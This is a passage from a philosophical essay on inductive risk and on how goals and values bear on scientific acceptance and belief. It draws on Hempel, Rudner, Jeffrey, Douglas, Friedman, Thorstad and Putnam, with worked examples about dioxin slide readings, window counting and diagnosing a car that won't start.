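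Inductive risk is the risk of harm from accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. The philosopher Carl Hempel introduced the term in 1965. He held that a value judgement is never evidence for or against a hypothesis. But he also held that setting a rule for accepting hypotheses requires deciding how good or bad it would be to accept or reject them, rightly or wrongly.

A short calculation shows how the costs of mistakes determine such a rule. Suppose a pathologist has to call each slide either malignant or benign, and her credence that a particular slide is malignant is *p*. A false alarm, which is calling a benign slide malignant, has cost *A*. A miss, which is calling a malignant slide benign, has cost *M*. Correct answers have no cost. Her expected costs are then:

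- if she calls the slide malignant: (1 − p) × A
- if she calls it benign: p × M

She should call it malignant when the first is smaller than the second, which means when

p > A / (A + M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, it is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. In signal detection terms, changing how bad each mistake is relative to the other moves her criterion but leaves her sensitivity unchanged.

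Suppose two pathologists examine the same 100 slides and agree on how likely each is to be malignant. One worries mainly about people getting cancer if the rules are too lax, and thinks a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm. The other worries mainly about mills closing if the rules are too strict, and thinks a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss.

| Slides | Probability of malignancy | Expected number malignant | Called malignant at a threshold of 0.2 | Called malignant at a threshold of 0.8 |
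|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.95 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 15 | 30 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| **100** | | **36.5** | **50** | **20** |

The first pathologist reports 50 malignant slides and the second reports 20. Each is doing the best she can by her own standards. Under the first pathologist's weights for errors, with a false alarm counting as 1, her method has an expected loss of 26 and the second pathologist's method has one of 71. Under the second pathologist's weights, the first method has an expected loss of 66.5 and the second has one of 21.5.

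But if you asked the pathologists how many of the slides were really malignant, both should say about 36.5. If the slides are independent, the true number is probably between 30 and 43, so both reports are very likely wrong as estimates of the total. The pathologists were trying to choose the least harmful label for each slide, not to estimate the total, so someone who adds up the labels is using them for a different purpose.

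The gap between 50 and 20 is nearly as large, in proportion, as the gap between Squire's 27 and the 1990 team's 9, so different thresholds could produce a disagreement of about that size between people with the same credences. This doesn't show that different thresholds caused the disagreement in the dioxin case, but Rudner and Douglas don't need to show that. Their claim is about what a scientist has to decide, consciously or not, to reason well.

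### Reporting the probability instead

The pathologists could avoid the problem by reporting the middle column of the table. Richard Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) proposed this for science in general. Jeffrey agreed with Rudner that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgement, and concluded that scientists should say how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept hypotheses, and let others decide what to do.

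Jeffrey's main reason is that one hypothesis can matter to many decisions. Take the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. A physician wants to know whether to give the vaccine to a child, and a vet wants to know whether to give it to a pet monkey. Suppose the evidence makes the hypothesis 99.9% probable, which is good enough for the monkey but not for the child. If the scientist accepts the hypothesis, she misleads the physician. If she applies the stricter standard to everyone and rejects it, she misleads the vet. If she reports the 99.9% instead, each can apply a suitable threshold.

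Jeffrey recognised that people can't act by degrees in the way they can believe by degrees. A skater who is 80% sure that the ice on a lake will hold can bet a small sum on it, but still has to either skate or stay off. The skater makes that decision, rather than the scientist.

Officials in Maine followed something like this division of labour. The state's Bureau of Health calculated that fish should contain no more than 0.15 parts per trillion of TCDD to keep the risk of cancer below one in a million, and no more than 1.5 to keep it below one in a hundred thousand. Mower's 1992 report gives both figures and notes that nobody had chosen between the two risk levels, though the state's environmental board had used the stricter one in its rules for spreading sludge on land.

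Rudner had anticipated a reply like Jeffrey's. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of *p* has still accepted a hypothesis, that the probability is *p*, and that accepting it also takes a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his proposal doesn't resemble ordinary science, since textbooks on electrodynamics list Maxwell's equations as laws, without probabilities.

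Jeffrey seems right that having a credence of 0.5 doesn't require accepting any statement about it. A pathologist can be unsure about a slide without forming an opinion about exactly how unsure she is. But when she writes "0.5" in a report, she has to choose that number over 0.45 and decide to stop looking at the slide. Rudner's point applies to both decisions.

Her values affect the total much less when she reports probabilities, however. If she writes 0.45 for each of the 30 doubtful slides when she should have written 0.5, the expected total falls by 1.5. If she has to call them all malignant or all benign, her choice changes the count by 30. Reporting probabilities doesn't completely remove the influence of her values, but it could make that influence too small for a regulator to worry about.

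### What a scientist settles along the way

A mind without limits could follow Jeffrey's advice completely. It would keep a probability for every possible combination of facts, and would never have to treat anything uncertain as settled. Real scientists can write down a probability for each of 100 slides, but they also have to decide which growths count as tumours, whether each slice shows enough of the liver, which statistical test to use, what caused the tumours, and how far results in rats apply to people.

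Ten such questions, each with two possible answers, give 1,024 combinations to analyse. To finish their work, scientists therefore treat most of the answers as settled. This is usually sensible, but the chance of a mistake grows with each answer they treat this way. If each of ten independent answers is 95% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

Rudner and Hempel wrote mainly about the moment when a scientist accepts a theory. Douglas showed that inductive risk arises much earlier, when scientists choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results. People who use the research can't apply their own values to these decisions, because they usually don't know that anyone made them. In Maine, for example, officials could choose between a risk of one in a million and one in a hundred thousand. But both calculations relied on an estimate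 of TCDD's potency, and if that estimate came from the slides, someone had already decided which doubtful growths to count.

The statistical test is a simple case. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than 5% of the time. A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but more misses. In toxicology a miss can be serious, because researchers often set each dose about ten times higher than the last. If they overlook an effect at one dose, they may declare safe a level at least ten times too high. Testing more animals would reduce both kinds of mistake, but according to a 1996 estimate that Douglas quotes, a two-year study of only 200 rats cost about $3 million.

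Interpreting the dioxin slides also raised the question of whether a low enough dose causes no cancer. None of the readings showed an effect at 1 nanogram. But suppose this dose gave cancer to one extra rat in a hundred. A group of 50 rats would have half an extra case on average, which nobody could distinguish from chance. The same rate in a population of millions would be a disaster.

There is also evidence for a safe dose. The 1990 team found tumours in 27 rats at the two higher doses, and the livers of 26 of them showed signs of acute poisoning. If the poisoning caused the tumours, a dose too small to poison the liver might not cause liver tumours. But according to the EPA's draft, high doses also poison the livers of male rats, which don't develop liver tumours, so something else must be involved. Douglas reports that countries which assumed a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much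 dioxin in the environment as countries that did not, such as the United States.

Concealing the doses from the pathologists doesn't fully solve the problem of classification. A pathologist who doesn't know which rats ate dioxin can't deliberately favour either side. If she is generous in calling things tumours, she will also find more of them in the undosed rats, so the difference between the groups may stay about the same. But Douglas points out that the signs of poisoning were visible under the microscope, so an experienced pathologist could tell which slides came from the two higher doses. Those slides also contained most of the doubtful cases, so the pathologists could foresee how a strict or generous policy would affect the result, even if they tried not to think about it.

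### The value-free ideal

Under the value-free ideal, scientists should not let social, ethical or political values influence how they judge evidence. They may use epistemic values, such as reliability and wide scope, because these serve the search for knowledge. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas explains that philosophers used to separate the discovery of an idea from its justification, and to hold that only reason and evidence mattered for justification. This is close to Weber's position and to the separation view.

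Douglas rejects the ideal, but she still limits how scientists may use values. She distinguishes two roles for them. In a direct role, a value is the reason for a choice. Values are a good reason not to experiment on people without their consent, but a bad reason to conclude that dioxin is harmless. In an indirect role, a value helps determine how much uncertainty to tolerate, given what would happen if the conclusion were wrong. Douglas thinks scientists should use values in this second way when they interpret evidence, unless they are almost certain to be right or a mistake would affect nobody outside their field, as in her example of research on the properties of atom beams.

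She also agrees with Hempel that, given a set of background assumptions, values don't affect whether evidence supports a hypothesis, so her argument doesn't require a different answer to the equal-evidence test. However much they care about rivers or paper mills, two pathologists with the same training and the same slide should be equally confident that it shows a malignant tumour, though they may still be right to label it differently.

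Ernan McMullin argued in 1982 that only the people who apply a theory need to consider the harm it could do if it were false. Douglas replies that scientists have the same duty as everyone else to avoid careless harm, and that people act on what scientists say because of their authority. This is persuasive about carelessness, but it less clearly gives a pathologist the right to decide how many jobs to sacrifice to prevent a case of cancer. A legislature could make that choice openly, and voters could hold it responsible. If the pathologist has to make the choice because nobody else will look at the slides, she should at least report how she classified the doubtful ones.

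Isaac Levi also tried to keep moral values out of science, but he disagreed with Jeffrey about how. In *Must the Scientist Make Value Judgments?* (1960) and a second paper two years later, he argued that scientists do accept hypotheses, but that accepting a hypothesis as true is different from acting on it for a practical purpose. A scientist seeking the truth has to decide how serious each kind of mistake is, and Levi thought the aims of inquiry could determine this. In his view, being wrong and remaining undecided are both bad, whatever the practical consequences. The scientific community can also require all its members to be equally cautious.

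When scientists share a common standard, readers know what it is and can allow for it. The standard still produces a certain balance of false alarms and misses, which can harm people even if everyone adopted the standard for purely scientific reasons. Levi's approach can explain how scientists might agree on what to accept, but regulators shouldn't assume that the same standard is right for them.

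Gregor Betz defended the value-free ideal in 2013 in a way that takes more account of practical decisions. As Miller describes it in *Science, Values, and Pragmatic Encroachment on Knowledge*, Betz argues that some scientific statements are so well established that, for all practical purposes, nobody needs to doubt them, and that scientists can report less certain statements together with the probability of error. In the example of the 100 slides, they might say that between 20 and 50 are malignant, and explain that 30 could reasonably be classified either way. They would be very confident of this whatever they thought about mills and cancer.

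Miller objects that the phrase "for all practical purposes" brings practical concerns back in. Betz asks whether a statement is certain enough for the things people might do with it, and the answer depends on how bad a mistake would be. The objection is correct, but it may not be a serious problem for Betz. If a statement is certain enough for the most cautious person, it is certain enough for everyone else, so people with different values could agree to accept it. Jeffrey's complaint about strict standards doesn't apply either, because a scientist who reports a range doesn't have to reject anything the vet could have used.

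A more serious problem with hedging is that it takes effort from everyone involved. A range that allowed for every doubtful decision in a dioxin study might be too wide to help anyone, and a regulator who received a separate result for each of 1,024 combinations would have to ignore most of them. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that advisers can't avoid value judgements because of the form in which they have to communicate their results. For example, an adviser who can report only "likely" or "unlikely" has to choose one of them for a credence of 0.5.

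Scientists can still hedge about the few decisions that make the most difference. A committee of the US National Academies examined the EPA's assumption that dioxin has no safe dose, and recommended in 2006 that the agency calculate the risk both with and without that assumption. A regulator can use two estimates much more easily than a thousand, though giving both doesn't eliminate inductive risk.

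Many philosophers of science now accept that values have some legitimate influence on how scientists handle evidence, and want to know how to tell legitimate influences from corrupting ones. Bennett Holman and Torsten Wilholt called this "the new demarcation problem" in 2022. Some philosophers still defend the ideal of value-free science. In 2018 Liam Kofi Bright drew on the American sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois to argue that citizens of a democracy need to be able to trust scientists, and have less reason to if scientists adjust their conclusions for the public's good.

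### Whether the stakes affect what people know

If the stakes affect when a scientist should accept a hypothesis, they may also affect when an ordinary person knows something. Miller gives the example of Jack, who is about to board a train in Ottawa and asks a stranger whether it goes to Toronto. The stranger correctly says yes. If Jack doesn't much mind when he gets to Toronto, it seems natural to say that he now knows it is the right train. If he has a very important meeting there, it may seem that he doesn't know yet and should ask someone who works at the station.

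Pragmatic encroachment is the view that whether a person knows something depends partly on what is at stake for them. The more traditional view is that knowledge depends only on whether the belief is true and on things like the quality of the evidence. Miller notes that defenders of pragmatic encroachment and critics of value-free science both trace their ideas to Rudner, although the two groups have rarely discussed each other's work.

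Suppose the stranger's answer gives Jack a credence of 0.95 that this is the right train, and that an employee would always be right. Checking is worthwhile if taking the wrong train would be more than 20 times as bad as the effort of finding an employee, because there is a 0.05 chance that the train is wrong. Some philosophers argue that if Jack knew it was the right train, he could reasonably get on without checking. When the stakes are high he can't, so they conclude that he doesn't know. Critics question whether knowledge and reasonable action are so closely linked, and whether people really talk about knowledge in the way the example suggests.

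The calculation uses the same credence of 0.95 whether or not Jack has a meeting. The stakes may determine whether he should check and whether we say he knows, but they don't make the train any less likely to go to Toronto. Pragmatic encroachment can therefore be true even if the answer to the equal-evidence test is yes.

In *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment* (2014), Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder explain why the stakes might affect belief but not credence. People don't have the time or mental capacity to consider every possibility in every decision, so they need to treat some uncertain things as true. Ross and Schroeder propose that believing something is at least partly a disposition to treat it as true by default. Whether it is reasonable to treat a statement as true depends on what could go wrong. Jack can reasonably ignore a 5% chance of being on the wrong train when little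 depends on it, but he should take that chance into account when a lot does.

On this explanation, goals influence belief because minds are limited. An unlimited reasoner could use exact credences in every decision and wouldn't need to treat anything uncertain as true. The explanation is therefore a better argument for entanglement than Putnam's argument about cruelty, which would also apply to an unlimited mind. But someone who favours separation can accept the explanation and say that a belief, in this sense, combines an estimate of what is true with a policy about when to stop worrying, and that goals affect only the policy.

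That reply works as long as the person still has the estimate. Jack does, and can say how sure he is if you ask him. But people have forgotten where most of their beliefs came from, and may have no separate record of how strong the evidence was. They treat the belief as true, even though their goals at the time may have helped determine whether they formed it. If they later rely on it for a higher-stakes decision, they may not realise they ought to check it.

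Miller goes further and argues that scientific knowledge itself reflects value judgements. He cites psychological evidence that people can't reason objectively about things they care about, and adds the principle that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If scientists can't keep their values out, he argues, they can be justified in accepting theories that they might not have accepted with other values. The principle is a good reason not to blame them, but a weaker reason to think their conclusions are correct. People can do their best and still be wrong, as the animal with no memory to spare for its alarm's error rates was when it believed in predators that weren't there.

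Later researchers can sometimes find such mistakes, but only if they have more than the conclusion. A table entry of "27 of 50" doesn't show which livers Squire was sure about and which he nearly left out. The 1990 team could reconsider each liver because somebody had kept the slides.

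## Counting windows while ignoring everything else

While Robert Squire was rereading the rat livers, he could also have learned a lot about the traffic outside and the grain of his desk, but he was surely right to ignore both. In *The Epistemic and the Zetetic* (2020), the philosopher Jane Friedman argues that this ordinary neglect conflicts with rules about belief that nearly all philosophers of knowledge accept. If she is right, people's goals help determine which beliefs they may form, as well as which questions they ask.

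### An hour outside Grand Central

Suppose someone in the window business needs to know by the end of the day how many windows the Chrysler Building has. She stands outside Grand Central Station and counts them, which takes an hour of concentration. She could learn many other things in that hour by watching the crowd or drawing conclusions from what she already knows. She could work out what time it is in Shanghai or, if she had passed someone walking a dog, that the person was not walking a peacock or a polar bear. But if she does much of this, she'll lose count.

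Friedman calls the norms of inquiry "zetetic", from a Greek verb for seeking. The one she relies on is roughly this:

- If you want to find the answer to a question, you ought to take the steps that are necessary to find it.

She sets it against two norms about belief:

- If you have excellent evidence for something, you may believe it.
- If you are in a position to know something, you may come to know it.

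To find the number of windows, the counter ought to concentrate for the next hour. If you ought to do something at a certain time, you may not do anything then that would prevent it. Studying the crowd would stop her counting, so she may not spend the hour forming beliefs about it. This conflicts with the norms about belief, which allow her to form those beliefs because she has excellent evidence about the crowd.

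She can still obey all three norms, since nobody has to use a permission, but the norms contradict each other about what she may do. Some philosophers make the stronger claim that people *ought* to believe whatever they have excellent evidence for. If they are right, the counter will break at least one norm whatever she does.

Friedman would give up the general permission to believe what the evidence supports, and she admits that this has awkward results. Suppose you should be working out your share of a restaurant bill, but you eavesdrop instead and learn that someone at the next table had 28 people over for Thanksgiving. You now know this, but without the general permission, you weren't permitted to form the belief. Friedman therefore has to say either that you aren't justified in believing something you know or that your belief is justified although you had no permission to form it, and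 both seem odd.

The counter's goal affects which beliefs she forms, but as Friedman points out, it doesn't lead her to believe anything her evidence fails to support. If a passer-by asks her whether the traffic light is green, the right answer still depends on the light. Defenders of the separation view can accept this much, since they already expect goals to decide how people spend their time. Unlike Putnam's argument about cruelty, though, this conflict does depend on the limits of the mind. Friedman allows that a creature with far greater powers might count the windows and take in everything else.

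### Keeping trivia out

In *Change in View* (1986), Gilbert Harman had already used the limits of the mind to argue against an old ideal of rationality, that people ought to believe everything that follows logically from their beliefs. A single belief has endless logical consequences. If you believe that it's raining, you could add that it's raining or snowing, or that it's raining or Paris is in Peru. Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota (2022), in *In Defense of Clutter*, quote the rule Harman proposed instead: "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities". They explain that his reason was that people have limited cognitive resources and ought to use them wisely.

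Harman also held that you should add a new belief only if you are interested in whether it is true. Your goals then affect which questions you should form beliefs about, but they give you no reason to favor a particular answer. The cellist who wants the flat is interested in whether the roof leaks, so she has a reason to form an opinion about it, but not to prefer the opinion that the roof is sound.

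Friedman says her own argument isn't about clutter, since the counter may ignore things that are important to her. If an old friend walks past while she is counting windows on the fortieth floor, she may not notice, even though she would have been very glad to know, because she can't do everything at once.

Harman often argued that one way of revising beliefs is too hard for people, so another way must be the rational one. Millgram (1991), in *Harman's hardness arguments*, treats these arguments as a lesson in the pitfalls of reasoning this way. Such reasoning does need care. If the only practical way to estimate the size of a crowd is to count one row and multiply, you can't be blamed for doing that, but your estimate may still be badly wrong.

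### Judging the search and the belief separately

A common reply to Friedman is that her norm of inquiry is practical, so it belongs with norms about how to spend time and money. *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?* defends this reply. Domínguez, in *Unzipping the Zetetic Turn*, likewise holds that norms of inquiry apply to what people do when they inquire, while epistemic norms apply to beliefs and how people form them. The two kinds of norm may then not contradict each other, just as the rules of chess aren't wrong to allow a player ten minutes to think when a fire in the kitchen gives her reason to leave at once.

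Friedman answers that many philosophers think people should follow their evidence because that is a means to knowledge. A norm can therefore be about means and ends and still be epistemic. She also asks, "What's so special about the moment of belief formation?" She adds that calling her norm practical doesn't remove the problem, since practical norms would then regularly forbid people from forming beliefs their evidence supports.

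The last point seems right, but defenders of the separation view can accept it too. Whether we call the norm practical or epistemic, it governs when the person counting windows should stop looking at the crowd but doesn't determine how many people are in it.

Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, agrees with Friedman that philosophers should pay more attention to inquiry. Like Simon, he treats the mind's limits much like the body's. People don't have to do reasoning that is beyond them, just as they don't have to lift a five-ton boulder, and reasoning they could do may not be worth the time.

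Thorstad thinks it is often rational to use a heuristic, usually meaning a method that considers only some of the evidence or draws only some of the conclusions the evidence supports. Heuristics save effort, as settling for "good enough" does in Simon's model, but they can also be more accurate than a fuller calculation. A complicated rule that fits a few past cases perfectly often reflects accidents of those cases, which make its predictions worse, while a simple rule ignores them. In such situations, even people who want only the truth and don't mind the effort have a reason to leave out evidence.

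Jennifer Carr objects that theories of bounded rationality tend to make rationality a matter of convention. A society of people with limited minds has to settle on a short list of rules for forming beliefs, and several lists might serve it equally well. Thorstad replies that this problem comes from a separate theory, the theory that people call beliefs rational to coordinate on shared rules. Someone can reject that theory and say, for example, that people should think in whatever way makes their own beliefs most accurate, given their limits.

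Thorstad answers Friedman in *The zetetic turn and the procedural turn* by judging an inquiry separately from the resulting belief. He describes a head of security, Gertrude, who has 17 hours of video of a customer, Bonnie. After one hour she has extremely convincing evidence that Bonnie has been shoplifting, but she watches the other 16 hours before making up her mind. Her inquiry was a waste of time, but the resulting belief is perfectly rational.

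A sensible inquiry can also lead to a belief that the evidence doesn't support. Loeb is mildly curious whether Mainz has more people than Lübeck. The first two dozen facts he thinks of all favour Mainz, including the fact that it is a state capital, so he stops and concludes that Mainz is bigger. But everything Loeb knows, taken together, supports Lübeck. Thorstad thinks we can call Loeb's inquiry sensible and his belief unsupported without changing the traditional norms of belief.

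Herbert Simon's different view would make Loeb's belief rational because it came from an appropriate way of thinking. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates a difficulty with this view using a traveller who books the first hotel room that costs under $150, lies within five miles of a conference and meets a few other conditions. This method is sensible, but it can lead her to turn down an excellent $100 room six miles away and take a barely satisfactory one at the top of her price range. If she found out, she would probably want to change her booking, which is hard to explain if the choice was as rational as the method.

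Loeb's case also tests whether goals affect belief. Suppose a quiz contestant knows exactly what Loeb knows but will win a car if she answers correctly. She searches her memory for longer and concludes that Lübeck is bigger. The two reach opposite beliefs because they have different things at stake. If their evidence is everything they know, then the contestant responded to it correctly and Loeb did not. If it is only what each of them called to mind, then they had different evidence. On either description, not caring much doesn't make "Mainz" the right answer.

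### Giving up one truth to gain others

Someone might still defend Loeb's belief by saying that his habit of stopping early leaves him time to get many other things right. Berker (2013) argues against this kind of defence in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*.

Consequentialists in ethics judge actions by how much good they bring about, which usually commits them to accepting a loss in one place for a larger gain elsewhere. Berker thinks much of recent epistemology has the same structure. Philosophers name certain goals, usually having true beliefs and avoiding false ones, and count a belief as justified if it serves those goals. If so, they should also accept trade-offs between beliefs. In a familiar example, an atheist scientist can get a grant only if she sincerely comes to believe in God, and the grant would let her discover a thousand truths. Even if she is wrong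 about God, she gains far more truths than she loses, yet hardly anyone would say that the grant justifies her belief.

According to Berker, even philosophers who openly accept the consequentialist approach to belief don't accept all such trade-offs. He concludes that they should abandon the approach. They could instead modify it to rule out the worst cases, as consequentialists in ethics have done, but he argues that no modification rules out enough. They could also accept the trade-offs, but the grant example shows how strange that would be.

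If Berker is right, the time that Loeb saves can justify his decision to stop thinking about Mainz, but not his belief about it. People have to divide their time among questions, and the window counter gives up hundreds of truths about the street to gain one about a building. It would be quite different if she changed her estimate of the number of windows because a wrong figure would lead her to more truths about the street.

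### An explanation that never came to mind

The best argument for the entanglement view concerns hypotheses a person never considers. To use Bayes' rule, you have to divide your credence among the possible explanations, but a limited mind can't list them all.

A driver turns the key in her car and hears nothing. A mechanic beside her thinks of three explanations, and let's suppose his credences are right. The driver has to leave in ten minutes, so she thinks of only two faults, both of which she could fix by then. She treats these as the only explanations and divides all her credence between them.

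| Explanation | Mechanic's credence | Driver's credence |
|---|---|---|
| The battery is flat | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| The gear lever is not in "park" | 0.3 | 0.33 |
| The starter motor has failed | 0.1 | (never considered) |

Both of them heard the same silence. The driver may know that starter motors fail, and she has no reason to hope for a flat battery rather than a misplaced lever. Yet her goal has changed how likely she thinks each of those two causes is.

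The change can also favour what she hopes is true. The driver is certain that she can fix the car, because she considered only faults she could fix, while the mechanic's credence that she can is 0.9. Suppose a taxi would have to leave now to get her there on time. If being late would be more than ten times as bad as paying for the taxi, she should phone for one, but someone who is certain of fixing the car won't see the need. She ends up with a hopeful belief without wishful thinking, since she ignored the faults she couldn't fix only because considering them was no use to her.

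Defenders of the separation view can reply that the driver has the right answer to a narrower question. If the mechanic also assumes that the fault is either the battery or the lever, the mechanic's credence in the battery should be 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67, the same as the driver's. Both think the battery is twice as likely as the lever.

In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a model of how people should revise their credences when they become aware of new possibilities. People should reduce their credences in the old possibilities proportionally, so the ratios between them stay the same. If a word from the mechanic makes the driver think of the starter motor, and she gives it 0.1, she multiplies her other credences by 0.9 and gets 0.6 and 0.3.

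But the ratio doesn't always stay the same. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argued in 2021 that becoming aware of something new can change how the old possibilities compare. The stain on the cellist's bedroom ceiling is an example. Of every 26 flats with a damp stain, 18 had a leaking roof and 8 had a sound roof and condensation, so her credence in a leak was 0.69. Now suppose that those figures left out burst pipes, and that another 10 flats have a sound roof and a stain from a burst pipe in the loft. A leaking roof is still more likely than condensation by 18 to 8. But the cellist wants to know whether the roof leaks or is sound, and the odds of that were 18 to 8 and are now 18 to 18. Her credence in a leak should fall from 0.69 to 0.5.

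Another reply is that the driver should have kept some credence for "something else". If she had set aside 0.1 and divided the remaining 0.9 two to one, she would have had credences of 0.6 and 0.3, the same as the mechanic's, without thinking of a starter motor. In 2017, Karni and Vierø extended their model to people who know they may be unaware of some possibilities.

This works if she can tell how much to set aside. She could go by her record: if she remembers 50 earlier puzzles, and in 5 of them the answer was something she hadn't thought of, then 0.1 is a reasonable amount. But keeping such a record takes memory, just as it did for the animal with the alarm. She also has to decide which puzzles are similar enough to count, and whether she can learn anything about the ones she thought about for a minute from the ones she thought about for an hour.

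For an unfamiliar kind of problem, she may have no useful record. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that even scientists have a poor record with fundamental theories. He says they have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that the evidence at the time also supported and that later scientists accepted.

Even if the driver starts with the right credence in "something else", she has to revise it as she learns more. Suppose she switches on the headlights and they shine brightly. She thinks this had a probability of 0.05 if the battery is flat and 0.95 if the lever is in the wrong place. But "something else" doesn't give bright headlights a definite probability. If she guesses 0.95, Bayes' rule raises her credence in "something else" from 0.1 to 0.23. If she guesses 0.1, her credence falls to 0.03. The mechanic can do the calculation because he knows that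 a broken starter motor doesn't affect the lights.

She could spend longer looking for other explanations, but then she would have to decide how long, which also takes time. Thorstad describes a similar regress for someone deciding how much to save for retirement. Before choosing an amount, they could choose a method for choosing it, and before that, a method for choosing methods. People have to stop somewhere, and where they stop depends partly on what they want.

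So a limited agent usually can't know exactly how much to reserve, but reserving something is better than treating the list as complete. The right amount still doesn't depend on what the agent wants. Two drivers with the same record of surprises who have thought about the same faults for the same length of time should reserve the same amount, even if one is desperate to leave and the other would rather stay home.

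The equal-evidence test requires people to share their starting credences, so the driver and the mechanic don't show that the answer to it is no. The driver had no starting credence in a broken starter motor, but her goal was the reason. A defender of entanglement can fairly say that goals affect what people think of before any evidence comes in, so the test will hardly ever apply to two limited agents with different goals. The forager and the painter in the earlier mushroom case could settle everything by telling each other what they had perceived, but the driver and the mechanic perceived the same thing and need to share their ideas as well.

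### Whether "is" depends on "ought"

"Leave room for explanations you haven't thought of" is an "ought" because it is advice about how to reason. The blogger Jessica Taylor argued in 2019 that every claim about how things are relies on at least one "ought".

Taylor believes that there is a plate on her desk. She can explain this belief by saying that she sees the plate, and that her visual system is there to give her accurate information and is working well. She thinks that saying this about her visual system is close to saying that it does what it ought to do. Taylor uses "ought" to mean a standard that an agent is trying to meet, somewhat as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. A mathematician who believes a theorem because she has checked the proof relies on norms more directly. She has to try to read the symbols correctly and follow each step, because otherwise she hasn't checked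 the proof.

She is right that people can't separate their beliefs from their trust in where the beliefs came from. Suppose your credence that there is a plate in front of you is 0.5, and you think your eyes would show you a plate whether or not one was there. Seeing a plate should then leave your credence at 0.5. It should rise only if you think you are more likely to see a plate when one is there than when one isn't.

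But that is a factual belief about your eyes. One of Taylor's readers suggested restating her example without any "ought": if my visual system is reliable, there is very probably a plate on the desk. Taylor thought the idea of a function would be hard to remove in practice, but the restatement seems to contain everything the belief about the plate needs. The proof is a better example for her because checking is something a person does and can do carelessly.

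Other readers offered counterexamples. One said that a computer program can derive theorems from the axioms of arithmetic without accepting any norms. Taylor answered that the program can't ask where its axioms came from, and that a mathematician who relies on it has to follow norms to make sure its results are trustworthy. Another reader said that cats find their way around well without ever wondering what their eyes are for. Taylor replied that cats may follow norms of their own, and that her argument probably doesn't apply to them anyway, since it concerns agents that reflect on how they know things.

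These answers save Taylor's argument by narrowing it from every factual claim to the claims of reasoners who can justify their beliefs by explaining why their methods work. Most people don't do this most of the time, and they still have plenty of accurate beliefs. Those who do seem to have to try to meet some standards of reasoning. This also gives an independent reason to doubt that facts and values are separate, because it would apply to a reflective mind of any size.

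### Simplicity, coherence and wanting

Scientists prefer theories that are simple, coherent and plausible. In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy*, Hilary Putnam argues that these are values too, since calling a theory simple or coherent is partly a way of recommending it. His example is Alfred North Whitehead's 1922 theory of gravity, which, like Einstein's, predicted that the sun would bend starlight and accounted for the orbit of Mercury. Putnam says physicists accepted Einstein's theory and rejected Whitehead's fifty years before anyone thought of an observation that could decide between them.

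By Bayes' rule, if two theories make the same predictions, each observation multiplies your credences in them by the same factor, so their ratio never changes. Anyone who ended up much more confident in Einstein's theory than in Whitehead's must therefore have started out that way. Evidence alone can sometimes favour the simpler theory. Suppose one theory predicts exactly one result out of ten, and a more flexible theory allows all ten equally. If the predicted result occurs, it supports the first theory ten times as strongly. But this doesn't apply to Einstein's and Whitehead's theories, which agreed about everything anyone had thought to observe.

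If simplicity counts as a value, then values do affect how confident people should be, and the separation view is false as stated. Its defenders can reply that they meant other values, such as wanting a flat or hoping for peace. Putnam accepts that the values of inquiry differ from ethical ones because they help people describe the world correctly, but he holds that they are still values.

Norms of reasoning don't have to be moral norms. A poisoner working out a dose has to check her arithmetic and notice contradictions in her beliefs, just as a doctor does. If she is careless, she makes a mistake in reasoning but does no moral wrong by it. Some of Taylor's readers compared these norms to the rules of a game. Taylor thought a few of them are also moral, and gave the example of a mathematician who corrupts the journals with false theorems. He certainly does wrong, but by deceiving other people,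 which he could do while reasoning flawlessly.

A preference for simple theories can also come from an ordinary goal, because simple theories are easier for a limited mind to remember and use. That is a good reason to work with a simple theory, as engineers still do with Newton's theory of gravity for most purposes, but it isn't evidence that the theory is true. People can also judge a theory more plausible without wanting it to be right. For example, a friend of Whitehead's could have hoped that his theory would win and still have bet on Einstein's.

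## Agents that serve one goal and agents that serve many

Whitehead's friend could hope for one theory and bet on the other because his estimate of the odds was separate from his hopes. Simpler creatures may have no such separate estimate. When a hen finds grain, she makes a call that brings her chicks running. The philosopher Ruth Millikan pointed out in 1995 that a signal like this is both a report (there is food here) and an instruction (come and eat). The chick doesn't need to separate the two, because it always responds the same way. It would need the fact on its own only if it sometimes had a different use for it.

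### Perception as a set of icons

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman thinks human perception is much more like the hen's call than people suppose. In *Objects of consciousness*, which he wrote with Chetan Prakash, he compares the things we see to icons on a computer desktop. A blue rectangular icon doesn't mean that the file inside the computer is blue and rectangular. Similarly, something in the world makes an animal see a lion, but he thinks it almost certainly doesn't resemble one. His reason is that natural selection rewards fitness, meaning success in surviving and reproducing, and not truth for its own sake. *Fusions of Consciousness*, a later statement of the theory, concludes that the mathematics of evolution "flatly" contradicts the idea that seeing the truth must make an animal fitter.

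One critic objected that when a tiger is charging at you, seeing the truth improves your fitness. Hoffman agrees that you should run. He compares our perceptions to icons on a computer screen, and says we should take them seriously, because dragging the wrong icon to the bin can destroy a week's work, but not literally.

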